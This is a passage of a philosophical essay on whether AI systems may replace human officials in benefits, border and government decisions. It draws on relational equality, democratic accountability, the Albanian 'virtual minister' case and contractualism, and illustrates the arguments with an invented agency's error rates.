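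Sparks and Jayaram suggest that rule by algorithms makes people uneasy because they lose the ability to judge whoever judges them. A citizen can resent an official's decision, reproach him for it and expect him to feel the reproach. They think this mutual vulnerability may be part of what makes people equals. In a caste system, it is considered improper for the lower castes to blame the higher ones at all. Sparks and Jayaram compare a society without mutual vulnerability to a marriage in which the partners share every decision fairly but never care about each other's resentment or approval. Something seems to be missing from that marriage, though they concede that a society isn't much like one.

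People can criticise a machine's decision, but it makes little sense to resent the machine. They can blame its designers, who may truthfully say that they didn't foresee the result. Sparks and Jayaram note that rigid bureaucracies create the same frustration, because a clerk who had no choice about a decision is a poor target for blame. An officer who works in a distant office, refuses people's claims and never learns how they reacted offers them little more than a machine does.

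An official who is sensitive to people's resentment is probably sensitive to their charm as well. A claimant who depends on such an official has a reason to smile and defer to him, which is what Pettit's eyeball test is supposed to rule out. The agency could avoid most of this danger, and keep much of the benefit of an official who is sensitive to resentment, by having a machine decide the claim and a named official who answers for the system meet people who think it has wronged them. That official needs the power to have the system corrected, or complainants' reproaches will achieve nothing.

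### AI at the border

Branford (2026), in *Dehumanising Borders*, applies this debate to border control. His main concern is relational equality, which he argues current borders already violate. Germans need a full visa for only 16 of the 54 African countries, but citizens of every African country need one for Germany. In 2018, Germany rejected about 22% of African applicants and about 2% of those from North America and Australia. These rates alone don't prove unequal treatment, since applicants may differ in relevant ways. But Branford also points out that requirements for the same visa vary with nationality, and that applicants often have little chance to explain their circumstances.

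To show that the wrong isn't only about money, he imagines two domes whose residents have equal resources. A single passage connects the domes, and only Dome A's residents control it. They come and go freely but keep Dome B's residents out. Nobody in Dome B is poor, yet Dome A's residents treat them as people whose wishes count for less.

Branford takes the case for using AI at borders seriously. Giving every applicant careful individual attention might take more staff than any government would pay for, and delays harm people waiting to cross. An AI system could conduct thousands of interviews at once, hold everybody to the same standard, and consider far more of each person's circumstances than a hurried official would. Rich countries could share the technology with poorer ones.

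He nevertheless rejects AI borders, partly because of biased data and unexplained decisions. He also argues that a system that processes only data can't recognise an applicant as a moral equal. People who take a problem to a company and get a chatbot already feel that their problem doesn't deserve a human's attention. Someone who has risked her life to reach a border would have much more reason to feel this. This complaint about recognition would remain even if a language model could take in her whole story.

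He thinks even a border system that worked perfectly would be objectionable, because a state that imposes one is exercising its power over migrants yet again. He allows that this objection weakens if applicants freely choose the AI, or if it only reconsiders cases that humans have refused. He also worries that the state would be replacing an unequal relationship with no relationship at all. A feudal lord could do the same by rolling dice to decide what happens to his serfs, and then deny that he was treating them as inferiors.

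The dice example shows that a ruler can't escape responsibility by using a device, but not that the device breaks his relationship with his subjects. The lord chose to roll the dice, can stop whenever he likes, and never has to live by the result, so the serfs are still his subjects. A fair lottery for military service also uses chance, but it needn't make anyone inferior if politicians' children face the same draw. Branford himself describes migrants as related to a country's citizens through a chain of officials and institutions. If the citizens' government installs an AI system in that chain and can remove it, the relationship survives, though it may be harder to see.

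Suppose an officer and an AI system would both refuse a Kenyan nurse under rules that would admit a Canadian with the same qualifications. Replacing the officer protects the nurse from his whims, but the rule that ranks her below the Canadian remains whether or not he is replaced. Border control also can't easily meet the conditions that Sparks and Jayaram set for automation, because the nurse has no vote in the country that refuses her, a problem that human officers don't solve either. Pettit, however, doesn't think that refusing someone entry is straightforwardly domination.

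Branford's argument is therefore a stronger case for changing visa rules, and for giving officials time to listen, than for human officials as such. His complaint about today's borders includes online forms where people tick boxes and upload documents. He allows for limited uses of AI, such as catching officials' mistakes, but warns that an officer who sees a risk score may stop looking at the person. A state could also let a system grant visas but never refuse them, which would give its officers more time with the people they might turn away.

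### People for the rich, software for the rest

So far the comparison has been between a society that uses human officials and one that uses machines. In practice, a society may use human officials for some people and machines for others. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* uses its title phrase for the unearned ability to avoid AI systems and receive personal treatment from humans.

On social media, about 0.25% of users are influential enough to bypass automated moderation. In child welfare, a parent described how prediction systems flag poor families who use mental-health services funded by Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. Wealthier parents who pay private therapists for the same conditions stay out of the data. They avoid investigation altogether rather than getting a human decision-maker instead of a machine, so assigning a caseworker to every flagged family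 wouldn't remove their advantage.

Privileged people can choose between a machine and a person, and sometimes they prefer the machine. Lévesque describes border schemes in which frequent travellers pay $100 and pass a background check, then go through quickly with facial recognition. A refugee at the same border might want to get away from the computer and explain herself to a person.

Suppose a benefits agency decided claims by machine but offered a hearing before a human officer to anyone who paid $500. Even if the officers and the machine made the same decisions, the fee would mark some claimants as worth an official's time and others as not. This resembles Kolodny's example of a law on assaults that ranks people without making anyone less safe.

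Paying for a human officer might also get a claimant better results, even if officers are less accurate overall. Suppose that among 1,000 appeals, officers would wrongly approve 100 and wrongly refuse 20, while the machine would wrongly approve 30 and wrongly refuse 50. The officers would make 120 errors and the machine 80. But a claimant would still have good reason to pay for an officer, who is less likely to refuse her wrongly and more likely to approve her by mistake. Rich claimants would then benefit from the officers' leniency at taxpayers' expense.

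Giving everyone a human decision-maker would remove this inequality, and so would giving everyone a machine, so the inequality isn't a reason to prefer one over the other. If humans decided every case, the invented agency would make 400 more wrong decisions a year. Using machines for everyone would avoid those errors, and Lévesque accepts that AI can be fairer than the humans it replaces. It would also give powerful people a reason to care how well the system works. Lévesque quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who says that people introduce bad technology first among those who can't effectively complain, such as prisoners and migrants, and then extend it to people with more power. Faults might not last as long if ministers' families had to use the same system from the start.

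An agency could also let every claimant choose freely between a human and an algorithm, which would respect those who strongly want a person. But the choice would be only formally equal if the human route took six months longer, or if only well-advised claimants knew which route was more lenient. An agency with few officers could instead assign them to the hardest cases, or by lottery, so that neither money nor persistence determined who got one.

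Equal access to a decision-maker isn't enough when the parties are unequal. Lévesque reports that in Washington, D.C., 95% of landlords have lawyers in housing cases and 90% of tenants don't. AI legal help may be much better for a tenant than no help, but she still has to face her landlord's lawyer, who may be using AI as well. Giving both sides the same judge, human or machine, doesn't remove the landlord's advantage. A right to a lawyer whenever the landlord brings one would address it more directly.

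## Whether democratic accountability needs a human official

Voters elect a legislature, which passes the disability benefits law and keeps a minister in office. The minister directs the agency that employs the officers who decide appeals. So although nobody elects these officers, one who stops a claimant's income can trace his power back to the public, including the claimant. If an AI system takes over his cases, the decision-maker is something that nobody elected, employs or can punish.

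This worry would remain even if the system and the officer were equally accurate. A dictator's officials might decide every appeal correctly, but claimants could still object that they had no way to remove those officials.

### From the voter to the officer

Accountability involves authorising someone to use power, making her answer questions about it, and being able to penalise her for misusing it. If the invented agency belongs to a parliamentary democracy, each link in the chain works roughly like this:

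| Link | Authorisation | Answering questions | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters to legislature | An election | Candidates defend the benefits law in public | Members lose their seats |
| Legislature to minister | A statute and a majority's support | The minister answers members and committees | Members vote the minister out |
| Minister to agency | Regulations and the appointment of a chief executive | The chief executive reports and opens the books to auditors | The minister dismisses the chief executive |
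| Agency to officer | A job and a delegated power to decide | A supervisor or tribunal asks for the grounds of a decision | The agency disciplines or fires the officer |

The links between voters and officers are weaker in practice than on paper. People vote on dozens of issues at once, so a badly run benefits office seldom decides an election. Agencies also rarely punish officers for honest mistakes. If 40 officers each decide 250 appeals a year and make 1,200 errors between them, the average officer gets 30 appeals wrong, and the agency can't fire everyone with an average record. It punishes officers who lie, take bribes or leave files unread, and relies on tribunals to correct other mistakes.

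Replacing the human official with an AI system changes only the last row of the table. The agency can still authorise the system, and a tribunal can still examine the grounds for its rulings and overturn them. But nobody can penalise the system, because it doesn't mind being switched off, though doing so may prevent more errors.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to separate answerability from accountability. Engineers can make a system answerable by logging its outputs and auditing its performance. Accountability requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can sanction, remove or overrule. Engin and colleagues fear that when AI systems decide welfare or immigration cases, the designers, buyers and supervisors will blame one another.

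A statute could prevent much of this by making the agency's chief executive responsible for the system. She would have to certify its test results, and the minister could dismiss her if she certified them falsely or left a known fault uncorrected. She would then answer for thousands of decisions she had never seen, as ministers already do.

### A chain that ends in a machine

Engin and colleagues think this isn't enough for the most serious decisions. Their "non-delegable core" covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgments that nobody can fully specify in advance, and it can include welfare determinations. They argue that a human must take part in making these decisions, not only supervise or review the results afterwards. Their reason is that authorisation is a relationship between humans, not that humans decide better. A chain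 of authority that ends in an algorithm therefore "has not been traced to anyone".

Suppose a legislature debates the agency's AI system in public. Its members have read the test results and know that the system will get about 800 appeals a year wrong. They pass a law that names the system, limits what it may decide and makes the chief executive responsible for it. The governing party then defends the law at the next election. In this case, the system's power can be traced through the chief executive, the minister and the legislature to the voters, just as an officer's power can.

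Engin and colleagues describe traceable authority as a chain connecting decisions to the people whom the authority represents, with those people at the top and the algorithm at the bottom. To rule out this law, they must also claim that whoever or whatever is at the bottom has to be able to bear responsibility. But in their own account of older governments, a minister bore personal responsibility for every decision made under her authority, although she was not present for most of them.

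They reply that writing a system's rules is not the same as making its decisions, because no rule can settle decisions in the non-delegable core in advance. This is a good reply for the claimant who can walk 200 metres in a powered exoskeleton. If the legislature never considered exoskeletons, its vote doesn't show that it approved of the system's answer. The reply is much weaker when the law sets a 50-metre limit and the only question is whether a claimant can walk that far. Losing an income may be serious and hard to reverse, but that doesn't make the test vague.

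Legislatures could also use a second AI system to supervise the first. Engin and colleagues reject this because it lengthens the chain without adding anyone who bears responsibility. They are right that a second system can't replace the chief executive, but it could still help her find faults that she would have to answer for.

The legislative vote must meet some conditions, and the first is that the right legislature holds it. In the UK, the Scottish and Welsh governments run their own health services, while the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices. An AI system approved in London could therefore affect a health service for which voters in Wales hold the Welsh government responsible.

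The legislature must also find out about faults in time. In the bad year imagined earlier, a faulty update raised the system's errors from 500 to 3,500. The extra errors, if spread evenly, come to about 58 a week. If the chief executive reports every three months, around 750 people could suffer before anyone has to explain the fault.

Finally, the legislature must be able to reverse its decision. Engin and colleagues warn that today's governments can lock future ones into a technology. If the agency dismisses all its officers and nobody remembers how to decide an appeal, a later legislature may have the legal right to withdraw the system but no practical way to do so.

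None of this would work if machines also made the decisions at the top of the chain. Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions, though they could help people find information and hold leaders to account. Voting is valuable partly because citizens do it themselves and settle their disagreements by a fair procedure, so a model that predicted their votes could not fully replace it. If legislators let a model choose the benefits law, the public would not have authorised what the agency did under that law. This argument doesn't apply to a ruling on how far one claimant can walk, because her fellow citizens never took part in that decision.

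### What voters know about their government

Even if the public authorises a system, it may gradually lose its grip on how the system governs. The philosopher John Danaher raised this worry in 2016 about "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. Chomanski (2022), in a reply published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Rule by algorithm relies on algorithms, which are opaque.
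2. People can't understand, or take an informed part in, decisions that rest on something opaque.
3. Government decisions that people can't understand or take an informed part in aren't legitimate.
4. Rule by algorithm therefore undermines legitimacy.

This goes further than the publicity requirement because it requires participation as well as knowledge. Danaher still accepts that governments may sometimes rely on algorithms. He grants, for instance, that a short-staffed tax office may do well to let them choose whom to audit.

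Chomanski thinks the third step is too strong. He suggests that a lack of understanding and participation is a reason to think a decision is less legitimate, but one that other reasons might outweigh. He also argues that a system doesn't become comprehensible just because people could learn to understand it. In his example, a town invites everyone to a public consultation but holds it somewhere reachable only by helicopter. Learning to read code also takes considerable resources, and the people subject to welfare systems' decisions are often those with the fewest.

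This supports Danaher, but Chomanski then asks how much voters understand about government without algorithms. A single vote rarely changes a result, so it is rational for most people not to study policy. They have even less reason to study a tool for predicting child abuse if they never expect to meet a child-protection worker. When some cities offered residents mapping software to help them take part in planning, participation didn't increase. Chomanski concludes that if governments already impose decisions on people who don't know how officials reach them, voters may have little to lose from algorithms, and we should look at whether the results improve.

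He makes a similar point about officials with the example of a queen who judges criminal cases. She is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A wise adviser who never explains herself makes the queen's verdicts more accurate, so it seems good that the queen listens to her. If the queen developed an accurate instinct that she couldn't explain, we would welcome that too. Chomanski thinks we should then accept a queen who defers to the adviser whenever they disagree, since this would be just as accurate and no less transparent. Real judges may be hardly more transparent than the adviser. He cites research in which judges said they considered a defendant's ties to the community when setting bail, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

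The example leaves out the question of who should have power. A queen's subjects can't remove her, so they lose no democratic control when she defers to someone else. It would be different if an elected judge secretly let her brother decide her cases. Voters could object even if he was more accurate and his reasons were at least as clear, because they elected her and not him. If they had approved the arrangement and could end it, the objection would be much weaker.

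The argument about ignorant voters also doesn't account for how democracies divide the work of scrutiny. Hardly anyone reads the accounts of a benefits agency, but an auditor does, and a journalist or opposition politician can tell everyone else what the auditor found. Voters can then punish the government for a scandal they couldn't have uncovered themselves. This works less well if a system is so opaque that the auditor can't understand it either. Danaher's argument is therefore stronger against systems that no outsider can test than against systems that most voters will never study.

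Volkov (2025) makes a different criticism in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that opacity makes rule illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human rulers don't apply to them as strongly. That may make it harder to criticise a state run entirely by an algorithm. In the benefits case, though, the minister and the chief executive still have obligations, and choosing to use an algorithm doesn't release them.

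### Rule by nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because it is a system of offices in which citizens can hold no one responsible. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to account for itself, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, since no one can even be asked to account for it.

Having a human official make decisions does not necessarily prevent what Arendt called "rule by nobody." She was describing offices staffed by people. An officer can say that he followed the manual, his supervisor can say that she enforced it, and the person who wrote it can say that the minister wanted it, and all of them may be telling the truth.

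Australia's Robodebt scheme combined human and automated rule. Engin and colleagues report that officials gradually removed human review of the automated debt notices, that hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and that it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. They treat this as a warning about removing humans. More human reviewers might have stopped some of the notices, but humans also set up the scheme and kept it running, and the public still had to wait for an inquiry to learn what each of them had done. Because the scheme was unlawful, it is also a poor guide to what would happen if a legislature knowingly approved a system and named someone to answer for it.

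### Judges and central bankers

Democracies sometimes weaken accountability to voters on purpose. US federal judges keep their posts for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment, so that they can make unpopular rulings without fear. In the UK, the government sets a target for inflation, but a committee at the Bank of England decides interest rates, because a government facing an election might be tempted to cut them too far. Voters can't remove the committee's members, but the members answer questions in Parliament, and the governor must write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point.

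Appointed judges and central bankers can hold power legitimately even though voters can't punish them for how they use it. A critic therefore can't reject an AI decision-maker just because voters can't punish it. But the comparison doesn't show that a decision can be legitimate when no one involved answers to voters, because elected politicians choose judges and central bankers individually, usually after public scrutiny, and can still remove them for serious misconduct.

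A judge with a secure job can rule against the government that appointed her. An AI system has no such protection, because whoever controls its settings can change how it rules. If the agency that stops a claimant's payments also controls the system that hears her appeal, the system is less independent than a judge, even if it is more accurate today. The legislature could instead put the system under a tribunal that ministers can't direct. The system's independence would then come from the people who run the tribunal.

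### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania appeared to give a machine a much more senior role. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that President Bajram Begaj approved a new government for Prime Minister Edi Rama. It included an AI "minister" called Diella to oversee public procurement, the contracts that the state awards to private companies. The government presented Diella, which appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, as a way to fight corruption.

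Diella held no legal power. The decrees made the prime minister responsible for it. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant provisions, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law.

On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. According to the text of its announcement in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court held that using AI can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It also found that it couldn't review the provisions on any available ground, so it didn't approve the arrangement. It said the provisions affected only the prime minister and set no general rule, the members of parliament were not a party to a dispute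 between branches of the state, and there was no actual office-holder whose appointment it could check.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a program that processes procurement data and has no legal personality or rights. The rules on who may become a minister therefore didn't apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional. The decrees remain in force.

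Diella is therefore a poor example of a machine with authority, but it is a useful test of accountability. Under the court's view of AI, the prime minister can't avoid responsibility for a contract by saying that Diella, the minister for procurement, awarded it. When the actor Anila Bisha objected to the government's use of her face and voice for Diella, she was able to sue the Council of Ministers and a state-owned company, as Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports.

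The ruling also leaves a gap, because the rules about a minister's eligibility and other positions don't apply to Diella, which isn't a person. Yet the people who build and run it may be able to influence which companies win contracts. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* mentions corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. Investigations don't prove wrongdoing, but they show why the checks on a minister should also cover the people behind a system with a minister's title. The prime minister's legal responsibility also achieves little if he can't explain to a losing company why its bid failed.

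### Officials who can refuse

A better democratic argument for keeping humans lower down the chain is that they can disobey. Suppose a minister secretly orders the agency to stop payments to people in opposition districts. Many of the 40 human officers would have to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or go to a newspaper. If an AI system did their work, the minister might need the help of only one or two engineers.

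The equal-accuracy comparison tends to hide this advantage because it compares error rates while the government is behaving lawfully. But it would be rash to rely on the advantage too much, since officials have often carried out unjust orders. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on Robodebt, told her superiors that the scheme was charging people money they didn't owe, but it continued.

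The argument also doesn't require officers to decide every appeal. They only need to see enough cases to notice that something is wrong, and to have legal protection if they speak out. The agency could keep two officers to decide a random 500 appeals a year without seeing the system's answers, and then investigate every disagreement. At about ten appeals a week, they would normally find one of the system's errors every two weeks. After the faulty update they would find three or four a week, and would probably notice the problem within a month. They would also preserve some of the skills the agency would need if the legislature withdrew the system, though training enough colleagues to hear all 10,000 appeals would take time.

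Accountability therefore requires people who supervise the system, have the power to correct it, and have something to lose if they don't. It also requires a few people who regularly look at individual cases. A human doesn't need to decide each case when the law already sets the test. When the law doesn't, as with the exoskeleton, someone the public has authorised must set the test first.

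## What people affected could reasonably reject

Even if voters authorise the agency's AI system and can withdraw it, a claimant may object that the arrangement is unfair to her. The vote doesn't show that it is fair, because the majority may benefit from what she loses. Objections like hers are central to contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle permitting it.

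### Scanlon's test

T. M. Scanlon set out this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that his test compares individual complaints one at a time. Someone who objects to a rule must point to what it does to a person in her position. Her objection fails if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

In Scanlon's contractualism, people can't add their complaints together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong because each of the ten million has only slight discomfort to set against his death. The earlier break-even formula for human decisions relies on the kind of addition that Scanlon rules out.

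A complaint doesn't have to be about money or suffering. If a rule assigns burdens by race, the people burdened lose no more than they would if a lottery assigned the same burdens, but they can reject the rule because it fails to respect them. A claimant might therefore reasonably object to a machine deciding her claim, even if she never loses a payment because of it.

### Rawls and Forst

John Rawls imagined people making an agreement behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Each cares about her own interests but has to consider everyone's, because she could turn out to be anyone. In Scanlon's version, people know who they are and consider others because they want to be able to justify their actions to those others.

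Suppose people had to choose the agency's rule without knowing whether they would be claimants, officers or taxpayers. If they weighed outcomes by their probability, they would want few errors. If they followed maximin, making the worst outcome as good as possible, they might see little difference between the rules, because each leaves some disabled people wrongly without an income. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes a proposal by Leben to program self-driving cars with maximin, as if nobody knew whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adapts Scanlon's test for machines. Both proposals concern how a machine should choose and don't address whether it may hold power over people.

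*Transparency as design publicity* takes from Rawls the idea that we must justify a general scheme but not every decision made under it. On this view, using an algorithm that performs well and treats cases consistently is like administering a just institution, even if nobody can inspect how the algorithm works. But the law entitles a claimant to payments if she can't walk 50 metres, and a good overall scheme doesn't justify refusing her.

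Forst (2017), in *The Justification of Basic Rights*, starts from a right to justification held by everyone who lives under a political order. Its first condition, reciprocity, means that people may not demand what they deny to others, or impose interests and values that others needn't share. Its second, generality, means that everyone whom a norm binds must have an equal part in justifying it. Legislators who kept human officials for their own tax disputes but sent claimants to a machine would violate reciprocity. So would voters who insisted on human officials only because machines made them uneasy.

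An official could apply Scanlon's test alone, whereas Forst would want claimants to help choose the rule. Forst applies the strict conditions only to basic rights and leaves lesser laws to democratic procedure, so his theory may not favour any particular rule for the agency. In *Weapons of moral construction?*, Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) treat an equal right to justification as one of the three components of fairness in algorithmic decisions.

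### Three rules for the agency

The following comparison applies Scanlon's test in a way he does not, and its numbers are invented. Suppose every wrong first decision is a wrongful refusal that costs the claimant a year's payments. The agency can let the AI system decide, keep having its officers decide, or let the system decide and have an officer review any refusal on request.

Suppose that under the third rule, 400 of the 800 people the system wrongly refuses ask for a review, and reviewers correct half of those 400 refusals. Suppose also that 1,000 people the system rightly refuses ask for a review, and reviewers wrongly approve 100 of them.

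| Rule | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Claimant's risk of wrongful refusal | Who has the strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides | 800 | 0 | 8% | Someone whom a reviewer would have rescued |
| Officer decides | 1,200 | 0 | 12% | Someone whom the system would have paid |
| AI decides, with review on request | 600 | 100 | 6% | Someone who never asks for a review, or who asks and wrongly loses |

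Claimants could reasonably reject the first rule, because adding reviews would keep 200 of them from losing a year's income. The 1,400 reviews would take about six officers if each handles 250 a year. The officers' salaries and the wrongful payments would cost each taxpayer very little, and taxpayers can't add their complaints together. This would change if the agency paid for reviews by cutting a service such as home care, because a person who lost her carer would have a serious complaint of her own.

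The choice between officers and the system is harder. Suppose an officer mistakenly refuses Maria, whom the system would have paid. She can say that she lost a year's income so that other people could have a human decide their appeals. Someone who would have won either way and only wanted a person to read his file has a much weaker complaint. But the system may mistakenly refuse Owen, whom an officer would have paid, and he would lose as much as Maria. The officers who lose their jobs also have a serious complaint, though the agency can answer much of it by finding them other work.

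### Before the decision

If we ignore reviews, each claimant faces a 12% risk of error from an officer and an 8% risk from the system. Ex ante contractualists judge a rule by people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, so they discount each complaint by the chance that the harm won't happen.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains this view with an example from its leading defender, Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick would choose the second, even though about 1,000 children will probably die, because it gives every child better prospects.

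The agency could offer Owen the same justification, that when it had to choose, the system was the better bet for him. He can reply that a human decision was worth more to him than a four-point reduction in risk. His reply brings back the threshold from the break-even formula, but now each claimant weighs her own risk against her own wish for a human decision. The Encyclopedia notes the worry that, when everyone faces the same risks, this approach becomes utilitarianism in practice.

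Holm and Loi, in *Algorithmic Decision Making and Morally Permissible Risk Imposition*, apply contractualism to algorithms in a similar way. They treat an algorithmic decision as imposing a risk of misclassification, which they measure as the probability of the error times the harm it would do, and ask whether the person affected could reasonably reject that risk. A human officer imposes the same kind of risk, although an agency is less likely to have measured it.

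Risks may also differ between claimants. Suppose 500 of them have a rare illness, and the system gets 20% of their cases wrong but only about 7.4% of everyone else's. It still makes 800 errors in total. Compared with having an officer decide, the risk of error is 8 points higher for people with the illness and about 4.6 points lower for everyone else. The strongest complaint now comes from those with the illness and is against the system, even though it would prevent 400 errors overall. The agency could answer it by sending those 500 appeals to officers, which would also cut the total to 760 errors.

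### After the decision

Ex post contractualists, who included Scanlon in 1998, judge complaints by how people will foreseeably end up. Owen's risk was only 8%, compared with Maria's 12%, but that doesn't make his loss any smaller, so on this view it doesn't make his complaint weaker than hers.

But it matters a great deal whether anyone is in Owen's position. If officers would have made all the system's errors too, nobody is, and the 400 people in Maria's position have a stronger complaint than anyone else. If the two sets of errors don't overlap, 1,200 people are in her position and 800 are in his, and each loses equally.

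The Encyclopedia discusses a similar deadlock, in which a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or a single swimmer on another. Some contractualists would toss a coin. Others say the single swimmer's claim cancels out the claim of one of the five, and the lifeguard should then save the five, because otherwise she would be treating the other four as if they weren't there. By the same reasoning, 800 complaints on each side cancel out, leaving 400 from people in Maria's position, so the agency should use the system.

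This result changes if being judged by a machine is itself a burden. Owen would then have lost a human decision as well as a year's income, so his complaint would be slightly stronger than Maria's. If the number of people affected matters only when complaints are equally strong, the agency would have to keep its officers even if they made thousands more errors than the system.

That would be a powerful argument for human decision-makers, but the same reasoning has implausible implications in other cases. Derek Parfit imagined a choice between sparing one person 100 years of agony and sparing a million people the same agony for 100 years minus a day. It is hard to believe that the extra day is reason enough to spare the one person instead of the million. A contractualist can reply that complaints this close are on a par, so the number of people may decide between them. The lack of a human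 decision could then justify keeping the officers only if it were a substantial burden compared with losing a year's income.

### Why contractualists disagree about timing

Judging rules after the event, the ex post view, seems to forbid too much. Debris from planes will occasionally injure someone on the ground, and a severe injury is worse than the inconvenience to any one passenger of not flying, so air travel would apparently be wrong. Scanlon later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article. The ex post view still has defenders, and *The Luckless and the Doomed* argues that it remains viable.

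Judging rules by each person's prospects beforehand can make too much depend on ignorance. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must let him shoot either at the weak box or at the other 25. Shooting at the weak box would kill the person inside, while shooting at the others would leave each occupant disfigured but with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then favours letting him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why painting over the glass should make that acceptable.

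The agency could use the same loophole by never checking which claimants the system tends to fail. Everyone's risk would then appear to be 8%, and the people with the rare illness would seem to have no special complaint. Frick would excuse the agency's ignorance only if finding out took more resources than people could justifiably expect it to spend. Since rerunning old files takes few resources, the agency will rarely have that excuse.

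Endörfer objects that when some people bear a risk and others get the benefits, the ex ante view can't explain why the injured should be compensated for their whole loss and not just a discounted sum. The agency can weaken both Maria's and Owen's complaints by promising to restore lost payments in full, and to pay damages for the hardship, whenever an error comes to light.

Two recent proposals tend to favour the system. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that we owe justification to actual people, so positions that someone certainly occupies should generally take priority over positions that may be empty. Officers make 400 more errors than the system, so at least 400 people must be in Maria's position. The agency doesn't know whether anyone is in Owen's position until it compares individual cases, though in practice it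 would probably find someone like him quickly. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Maria and Owen lose the same income, but claimants face a smaller risk under the system.

### Reasonable objections and strong feelings

These comparisons leave open how much weight to give the complaint that no human decided. The strength of the public's preference for humans doesn't settle this, whether or not that preference is a bias. Scanlon asks what people in a given position generally have reason to want, not what a particular person happens to want. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a woman called Curious climbs over safety barriers around toxic waste because the warnings intrigue her. Her curiosity doesn't give her reasonable grounds to reject warnings. A claimant who objects to an automated decision only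 because he hates computers is in a similar position.

Some unusual objections deserve more respect. Jeb, an Amish farmer, rejects modern life and gains nothing from the planes that fly over his land. He has thought his view through, and dismissing it as eccentric might fail to respect him as a rational agent. A claimant with a settled religious objection to judgment by machine is more like Jeb than Curious. Her objection is a reason to accommodate her, but not to require that a human officer decide everyone else's case.

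Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, draw on Scanlon to argue that an algorithmic decision system is permissible only under principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. To judge this, they ask how reliable the system is, whether people are responsible for what it measures, how much is at stake, and who bears the burdens. Their main case is the Washington, D.C., teacher-evaluation model that Vredenburgh also discusses. The city fired teachers with roughly the lowest 2% of scores in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011, although the model couldn't reliably separate bad teaching from the effects of pupils' poverty.

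None of Rubel and colleagues' four criteria depends on whether a human or a machine decides. A head teacher who fired staff because their pupils were poor would fail the test just as badly. The researchers say their list is incomplete, so an objection to machines as such could be added, but the list doesn't include one.

A claimant can reasonably reject any rule that denies her reasons or a real hearing. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing an algorithm's inner workings does. A machine could provide such an explanation. Pasquale would still want a human to answer the claimant, but a contractualist would have to explain what else she gains from that.

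Contractualists sometimes let respect outweigh the number of people harmed. In a variant of the toxic-waste example, a city can warn its residents or remove the waste secretly. Warnings lead to more injuries because some people ignore them, but secrecy gives nobody the chance to avoid harm. Rahul Kumar thinks officials must issue the warnings, since everyone has reason to object if officials hide important information because they think the public can't handle it. A defender of human officers can't easily appeal to respect for claimants in the same way to justify 400 extra errors, because Maria, unlike the residents who ignored the warnings, had no way to avoid her officer's mistake.

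### Letting people opt out

Maria could have avoided it if the agency had let claimants choose between an officer and the system before the first decision. Scanlon thinks people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on how they respond to the options they have. For example, someone who forgets to collect his theatre tickets by the deadline can't complain that he missed the play. A choice would also answer part of Stone and Mittelstadt's worry about consent, that people often can't avoid automated systems or understand them.

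Suppose 2,000 claimants choose an officer over the system. Officers will wrongly refuse about 240 of them, 80 more than the system would have. If the agency told claimants the error rates, those 80 extra errors fall on people who accepted the risk. But a claimant who chose an officer because she wrongly thought officers were more accurate still has a complaint if the agency never corrected her.

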